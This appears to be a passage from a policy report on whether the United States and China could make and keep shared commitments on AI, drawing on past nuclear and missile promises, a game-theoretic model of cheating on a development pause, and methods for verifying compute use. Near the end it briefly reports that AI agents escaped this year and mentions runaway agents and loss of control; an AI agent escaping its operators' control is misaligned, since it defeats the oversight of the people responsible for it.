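China made its most demanding promise at the Washington summit in October 1997. It agreed in writing to end nuclear cooperation with Iran after completing two minor projects, and it cancelled the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require this, and parts of the Chinese military and defence industry opposed it. In return, the United States agreed to activate a nuclear trade agreement that had been dormant since 1985, and President Jiang Zemin got the successful state visit he wanted. According to CIA reports, China was still keeping the promise in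 2001. This is the strongest argument for relying on an unenforced Chinese commitment, because keeping it meant giving up business and straining a useful relationship with Iran.

China's record of keeping its nuclear promises still has gaps. China has built or is building five reactors at Pakistan's Chashma plant, and the United States argues that only the first two comply with Beijing's commitments to other nuclear suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026).

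### Missile exports: a promise with movable edges

China's record on missile promises was much worse. Most of these promises concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, voluntary guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of their parts. Each time the United States obtained a promise, China interpreted it narrowly, and the next text had to close the loophole.

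| Promise | What happened next | How the promise changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92: follow the regime's guidelines | China shipped 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to a former CIA official; their advertised range was 290 km | The 1994 text covered any missile inherently capable of 300 km with 500 kg |
| 1994: export no such missiles | Chinese firms sold parts and production technology, and Beijing argued in 1995 that it had never accepted the list of controlled parts | The 1998 text covered equipment, materials and technology for nuclear-capable missiles in India and Pakistan |
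| 1998: prevent such exports | Help to Pakistan increased, and China argued that the missiles were not nuclear-capable | The 2000 text defined "nuclear-capable" and promised a public export law |
| 2000: help no country build such missiles | Washington accused a Chinese company of shipping parts in 2001, and China argued that older contracts did not count | China published export rules in August 2002 |

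Beijing published these rules 21 months after promising them and about eleven years after first promising to follow the guidelines. According to Medeiros, American officials contributed to the disputes by publicly overstating what China had promised.

The 1992 shipment also shows how one broken promise can lead to another. Medeiros thinks China probably sent the missiles in retaliation for an American sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing then tied its missile exports to American arms sales, but Washington refused to discuss the two together. Few Chinese officials accepted that exporting missiles was wrong, and many saw the guidelines as a way to preserve American advantages. Chinese officials had, by contrast, come to fear that more countries in East Asia would acquire nuclear weapons.

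China has kept its narrowest promise. The Congressional Research Service notes that US government reports indicate China no longer transfers complete missile systems. But in April 2026 the State Department still named entities in China as Iran's main source of a range of goods for its ballistic missiles. Beijing can blame private companies, though Vann Van Diepen, a former US official, argued in 2017 that weak enforcement "becomes a choice" after 20 years.

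### Calls that went unanswered

The two presidents have had a direct telephone line since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008, but Chinese officials have not always taken American calls during crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan and made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials, who did not take or return their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

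China also cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two presidents did not agree to restore military communication until November 2023. Washington sees such channels as most useful when relations are bad, while Beijing has tended to treat talks as a benefit it can withdraw when it is angry.

An earlier case is closer to an AI accident. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. American officials called the bombing a mistake and wanted to explain, but China froze talks on arms control and non-proliferation for about a year. If American AI agents damaged a Chinese power network, American officials would again ask Beijing to believe it was an accident. The new AI incident channel would help only if Chinese officials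 were allowed to answer before their leaders had decided whether to believe the American explanation.

The 2015 cyber deal is a more promising model. It included a hotline, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*, and a promise of timely responses when either side asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Officials were to meet twice a year to review the "timeliness and quality" of those responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The governments have announced no such review for the AI channel. A review would at least give each side a regular chance to complain about unanswered messages.

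### Promises that Washington dropped

China has its own complaints about broken American promises. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Instead, Medeiros reports, its annual military sales to Taiwan grew from $153 million in 1990 to more than $1.86 billion in 2000. Washington has long maintained that the promise depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement with Taiwan. This is a serious argument, but it resembles China's readings of its missile pledges, because each government relied on a condition that the other had not thought decisive.

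American politics can also delay a promise for years or undo it. The two governments signed their nuclear trade agreement in 1985, but Congress barred its use until the president gave assurances about Chinese exports, which no president did until 1998. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, a political commitment that China had helped negotiate, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying with its nuclear limits. Even a binding treaty may not last. In 2002 the United States left its 1972 treaty with Moscow on missile defences. Chinese strategists had expected this and had already begun to doubt the value of arms control because of it.

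China has more often kept a promise in name while interpreting it narrowly or letting companies ignore it, whereas the United States has more often announced its withdrawal, usually after an election. Partners can detect an open withdrawal more easily, but it is just as hard to plan for.

### How far does AI resemble these cases?

Promises lasted longer when outsiders could see a breach and Beijing either shared the aim or was getting something it valued.

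| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | What Beijing thought of the aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End nuclear cooperation with Iran | Fairly easily, since reactors are hard to hide | Accepted it in part | Held at least until 2001 |
| Export no complete missiles | Usually | Doubtful | Mostly held after 1994 |
| Export no missile parts | With difficulty | Doubtful | Lapsed repeatedly |
| Steal no trade secrets by hacking | Partly | Unclear | Fewer known intrusions, then charges of renewed theft |
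| Keep crisis lines open | At once | Accepted it only in calmer times | Failed in several crises |

A Chinese promise not to publish the weights of a dangerous AI model would resemble the promise on complete missiles, because everyone would see a breach on the day of release. The breach would be harder to remedy, though, since Washington had years to argue about the M-11s and nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. A promise about what a laboratory trains or tests in private would be more like the promises on missile parts and hacking, where the disputed conduct was hidden.

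China's motives for keeping a promise on AI would depend on what the promise covered. Its leaders now speak publicly about losing control of AI, much as their predecessors came to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. A limit on how capable models may become would be more like the missile guidelines, because it would favor whichever country is ahead. Beijing could then answer any complaint about its compliance by citing American chip controls, as it did with arms sales to Taiwan in the 1990s.

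Chinese companies are likely to be the main problem, as they were with missile parts. In the distillation dispute, US agencies say only that the Chinese government is "likely" aware of what they accuse its companies of doing. Under a promise worded like the one from 2015, Beijing could answer that it had not knowingly supported the companies' actions.

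## Under what conditions would both countries accept shared commitments?

Both governments are most likely to accept a commitment when neither would gain much by secretly breaking it. A promise to warn each other about escaped AI agents meets that condition, but a limit on training powerful models does not, because a country that secretly broke it could pull ahead. Each government would therefore want good evidence that the other was complying before it accepted such a limit. Some observers think the United States must widen its lead before Beijing will agree to one. Others would offer China something in return, and still others expect no serious deal until an accident frightens both sides.

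### When does keeping an agreement pay?

A government tempted to cheat can weigh what it would gain if nobody noticed against what it would lose if somebody did. Call the gain G and the loss L, both measured against what the government gets by complying, and call the chance of detection p. Cheating then brings an expected gain of (1 − p) × G and an expected loss of p × L. Compliance pays when the expected loss is larger, which happens when

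p > G / (G + L)

Suppose a country gains 6 from an undetected breach and loses 4 from a detected one. To deter a breach, the chance of detection must exceed 6/10, or 60%. If a breakthrough doubles the gain to 12, the chance must exceed 12/16, or 75%. If instead the loss doubles to 8 and the gain stays at 6, the threshold falls to about 43%. Hiding an accident might gain a country only 1, in avoided embarrassment, so with a loss of 4, any chance of detection above 20% would be enough.

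Governments can therefore strengthen an agreement by catching more cheating, by making the consequences of cheating worse, or by choosing a subject where cheating brings little advantage. They also have to want the agreement. A government that expects to win a race has little reason to sign, no matter how good the inspections are.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to a joint pause in frontier AI development by a leading country and a follower. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and the two countries plan to pause for 36 months. Each prefers a joint pause to a race, but would do best by advancing secretly while the other waited. If inspectors catch a breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the race resumes.

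With the values Gan chose, cheating secretly is worth 0.7 more than complying, and falling back into the race is worth 1.5 less. The formula requires only about a 32% chance of detection. But detection is useful only if the leader still has time to respond. At the start of the pause, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, twice its six-month lag, because it progresses mostly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

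The time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps doubling every six months. After two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months, even though neither country has advanced and the gap looks the same. Inspectors would have to find cheating faster, which costs more. After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

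| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

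Gan chose the values that each country places on winning, surviving and monitoring, so these dates are useful for showing which changes matter most, not as forecasts. The pause in the main example is also shorter than those in some well-known proposals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a US-China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is more than three times as long.

Even an agreement that passes the test offers limited protection. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Both countries might also race because each expected the other to. Leaders who thought a race would very probably end in catastrophe would have more reason to want an agreement, but they might also prefer to keep waiting after discovering a breach, in which case their threat to restart would deter nobody.

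Gan also leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets. Coe and Vaynman, political scientists whose work Gan cites, argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to attack it.

### Would a wider American lead help?

McGuire thinks a wider US lead in AI is the best way to get a deal. He argues that much tighter export controls could extend the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries, and would keep its word because the US could use its superior models to detect and punish a breach. In the simple model, a wide lead would raise both the chance of detecting a breach and China's loss if it were caught.

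He also writes that any agreement would currently be "impossible to verify". The two claims are consistent only if a wide lead would give Washington new ways to detect cheating, and he does not explain what those would be.

Gan's model supports part of the case, since a follower that is further behind takes longer to catch up. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches it adds 2.9 months. If these estimates are roughly right, protecting models from theft and distillation may delay the follower more than restricting chips, though Gan doesn't compare how hard each would be.

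But in the model, pressure can also make a pause harder to sustain. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 60%, the pause can hold only until month 2.9. The follower expects less from a deal that preserves its weak position, so it is more tempted to advance secretly. Maximum pressure could therefore give the United States longer to respond but also give China more reason to cheat.

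Pressure may also weaken Washington's interest in an agreement. McGuire expects China to welcome talks that put even modest limits on American AI, but an American government two years ahead would have little reason to offer such limits. Rendall and colleagues also warn that states can be quick to use force in a crisis if they believe the balance of power is shifting, even if they are wrong. A policy designed to convince Beijing that it is falling dangerously behind would encourage that belief.

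If the two countries were nearly equal and neither could expect to win, both might prefer to stop, and Beijing could no longer object that a limit would freeze an American advantage. But they would have less time to react. A follower with the leader's computing power, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If their models were equally capable, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. A pause could then hold only if a short lead were not decisive. In Gan's example, a pause could last about a year if a country needed a twelve-month lead to dominate its rival, but could never begin if six months were enough.

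Cheap monitoring will matter more if China closes more of the gap in computing power, because halving the cost of monitoring would make a pause possible even if the two countries were equal.

### Could Washington pay in chips?

Loosening export controls would give Beijing an incentive to make a deal and keep it. China gave up nuclear cooperation with Iran in 1997 partly because it wanted access to American nuclear technology. McGuire rejects this approach for AI because Washington would be helping its rival catch up and then relying on its good behavior.

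If the United States offered China computing power in exchange for its commitments, renting it out would work better than selling chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. The United States cannot take back chips it has sold, so China would have little reason to comply after a single large sale. Washington restricted such rentals in November 2026, so it could also offer to relax the restriction in stages.

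Better checks on chips would make a conditional sale less risky. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe methods that governments could introduce in about a year to confirm where chips are, whether the customers are legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for prohibited purposes. They write mainly about enforcing American export controls, but think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

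This exchange has two weaknesses. More computing power would let China catch up sooner after a breach. When Gan roughly doubles the follower's own research relative to the leader's and keeps the six-month gap, the pause can hold for eight months instead of nearly nineteen. Chinese regulators are also already wary of depending on American chips, and they would be warier of chips that came with American monitoring unless Chinese inspectors could check American data centres too.

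### A common enemy, or a common fright

Threats from terrorists and criminals are an easier starting point, because neither government wants them to succeed. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two academics who warned that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing could affect the world as the COVID pandemic did.

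Helping a rival with safety has a Cold War precedent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing other secrets.

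Both countries would benefit from keeping dangerous models from terrorists, but a rule against publishing such models' weights would hurt Chinese laboratories more than American ones, because Chinese laboratories rely on open releases. Cyberattacks are a harder subject than biological weapons, because each government has reason to fear the other's hackers as well as criminals. The Asia Society cites recent revelations of Chinese operations against American infrastructure as one source of distrust. It thinks biological and nuclear misuse may be the most workable early subject for exchanges.

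A frightening accident might change what both governments are willing to accept. McGuire points out that US-Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China never had a comparable experience, which he thinks helps explain its scepticism about arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also cites Cuba, along with the attacks of 11 September 2001, as evidence that a severe shock can lead rivals to cooperate quickly.

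Nobody can plan on a survivable disaster that is serious enough to persuade leaders to accept shared commitments. The Asia Society doubts that AI will have a single defining moment like the first nuclear test, because private companies develop it through rapid, incremental releases. An accident could also worsen relations between the two countries, as the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade did in 1999.

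This year's escapes by AI agents may have encouraged the two presidents to agree on an incident channel. But unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev, who agreed to a test ban, they did not go on to limit any activity. If a worse shock comes, leaders will be able to adopt only verification methods that already exist, so there is good reason to work on verification before there is political demand for it.

### What can inspectors check?

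To verify an AI agreement, inspectors must confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners claim and that nobody is using hidden ones. Baker and colleagues list six kinds of evidence that could help.

| Source of evidence | How it works | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Chips keep a protected record of their work | Needs much more research |
| Network taps | Devices record data moving between chips | Needs much more research |
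| Sensors such as power meters | Measurements show whether declared work adds up | Needs much more research |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Usable now, effect uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Usable now, effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | In use already, hard to share |

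The methods that rely on people are ready to use because arms inspectors and regulators have used them for decades. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods could eventually provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems. For example, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter alone cannot confirm that a data centre ran the work it declared.

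Another difficulty is that neither China nor the United States would rely on a monitoring chip made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design that avoids this problem. A device on the cables into and out of a data centre computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes.

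Inspectors could later pick records at random and ask the operator to reproduce the original data inside a secure facility. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have specified this device but not built it, and estimate that a demonstration version would take a small team of engineers a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the monitored cables. It would not directly prevent that work, and other inspectors would have to make sure the building had no hidden connections.

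Undeclared data centres are harder to find, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that the difficulty depends mostly on their size. A site with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses roughly 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

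These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide chips. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could match the largest Chinese training runs up to October 2026 in about two months. Intelligence agencies may detect more than public researchers, and the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study.

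Records of chip sales narrow the search for secret sites. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to trace because only a few companies make the essential parts and equipment. China would also have to let inspectors into its own chip factories, since it could otherwise supply a secret site with domestic chips.

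Governments therefore have a fair chance of finding a very large secret project but a much poorer chance of finding a small one. Their chance of finding a very large one may be high enough to meet a requirement like Gan's 32%, though nobody has measured it. As researchers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, more violations will be small projects.

### Who would carry out a deal?

The Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution able to put a serious agreement into practice. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which no one has both the knowledge to evaluate frontier models and the authority to give orders.

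In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing institute knows the most about evaluating models but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the institute's new head after four days because of their earlier job at Anthropic. The National Security Agency has more power but is hard for Beijing to trust because it is an intelligence agency. The Energy Department has some of the most relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

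China divides responsibility for the subject among even more bodies. The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate but have no authority over the military, the security services or the economic planners. The institutes that test models, several of them members of CnAISDA, do not appear to have arrangements for testing under classified conditions. One of the most capable, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner. American officials have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers so far, even when both attended the same summits.

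It is less clear that these agencies must exist before an agreement. Governments created most of their nuclear regulators after nuclear weapons already existed, and China wrote its nuclear export regulations in 1997, after it had made promises to Washington. The Asia Society itself hopes that talks will push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group. The need for such agencies also depends on what the agreement covers. A warning channel requires a few officials with the right access, while a joint standard for releasing models requires agencies on both sides that can test a model and overrule the company that made it.

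### What Chinese scholars ask for

Chinese scholars published their own conditions around the May 2026 summit, and AI Safety in China summarised their views. These scholars do not speak for the government, but they help shape its debate. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave the clearest list, of three principles.

Her first condition is reciprocity. Both countries would exchange incident reports, methods for evaluating models, and techniques for detecting deepfakes. China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules and reviews that the United States had defined alone. This would rule out an arrangement in which American officials test Chinese models and publish the results while keeping their own benchmarks secret. Reciprocity is compatible with a device like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, which both sides could inspect.

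Cai's second principle is bounded scope, which would cover high risks such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI in nuclear command. She doesn't want safety to become a reason to treat civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. McGuire also wants a narrow agenda, but for him that means keeping export controls out of the talks, so each side would exclude the subject on which the other has the strongest complaint.

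The overlap between the two lists still allows for incident warnings and work on shared threats, but few burdensome limits. A limit on training would need close monitoring of cloud services, and a rule on dangerous releases would have to cover open-source models. If Beijing holds strictly to Cai's second principle, it could sign only the easier commitments.

Her third principle is openness, meaning that AI governance must include developing countries and not become a club of a few powers. Including them would mostly add delay to a warning channel between two governments. But a limit on training would eventually need to include other countries, because they could otherwise overtake both signatories. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone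 would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and prefers small steps on risks that both countries clearly share. She suggests exchanges on how to evaluate models, a dialogue on terms, and joint or parallel exercises in which officials from each side rehearse an AI emergency. Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 nuclear statement and also cover non-military subjects, such as runaway AI agents, terrorist misuse and the effects of AI on jobs. Xiao's parallel exercises seem especially practical, because the two governments could respond to the same fictional accident and compare their responses without giving each other access to any systems.

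### Which subjects could come first?

Existing policies show where the two countries already agree. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and other bodies, and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

They found strong overlap between the two countries on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, and using AI itself to improve safety. These subjects hardly need an international agreement. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and outside audits. It was weak on disclosing information and controlling the inputs to AI, both of which a limit on training would depend on.

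The similarity could also be superficial. For instance, both countries tested models for hazardous chemistry, but a Chinese government think tank classed the topic as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American officials asked whether AI made a weapon easier to build than an internet search would.

Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024. Most of their American quotations come from the executive branch under Biden, whose main AI order Trump later revoked, and China has since moved closer to the American view of dangerous capabilities. The results are therefore a better guide to what negotiators might discuss than to what either government now wants.

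Bucknall and colleagues ask what safety research rivals can share without harming themselves. They consider four risks: joint work could speed up dangerous AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden weakness. They think rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and verification research than on infrastructure or evaluations.

Protocols are fairly safe because they mostly write down what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, need not reveal anything about a model. Joint evaluations are riskier, since a good test for biological weapons can show which knowledge matters most. In verification research, one side might build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

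Taken together, these studies and the limits of verification suggest a rough order:

| Subject | What compliance would cost | How easily the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and definitions | Almost nothing | Easily, since the text is public |
| Incident warnings | Embarrassment and some disclosure | Partly, when the victim notices the incident |
| Common testing methods | Staff time, some risk to secrets | Partly, by comparing methods and sample results |
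| Testing before every major release | Delay and less commercial secrecy | With difficulty, unless outsiders can repeat the tests |
| No open release of models above a danger threshold | Lost users, mainly for Chinese companies | At once for the release, with difficulty for the danger level |
| Limits on the scale of training | Growth, profits and possible military advantage | Fairly well at large sites, poorly at small ones |
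| Limits on AI research | The same, plus scientific freedom | Very poorly |

The more a commitment would require governments to give up, the harder it mostly is to verify, which helps explain why they have agreed only on the first few subjects. A ban on open releases is the main exception, because governments would give up a lot but a breach would be obvious. The two governments would first need common testing methods to agree on which models were too dangerous to release. China would probably also want an American concession of similar value.

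Limits on training would require far more. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a threshold several existing models had already exceeded. It would also move any group of more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Satellites can reliably find only sites more than 600 times that size, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches.

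The draft also covers research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build stronger models within the limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors and automated reviews of code. But about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, too few for any known method to find reliably. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to watch. Watching them is becoming less useful as AI systems, which anyone can copy, take over more of the research.

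Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology and risk leaking secrets. They think the danger of extinction justifies these drawbacks, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Their plan therefore includes a staged version that would build up from present conditions. Everything the two governments have announced is compatible with an early stage, but neither has proposed accepting the drawbacks of a later one.
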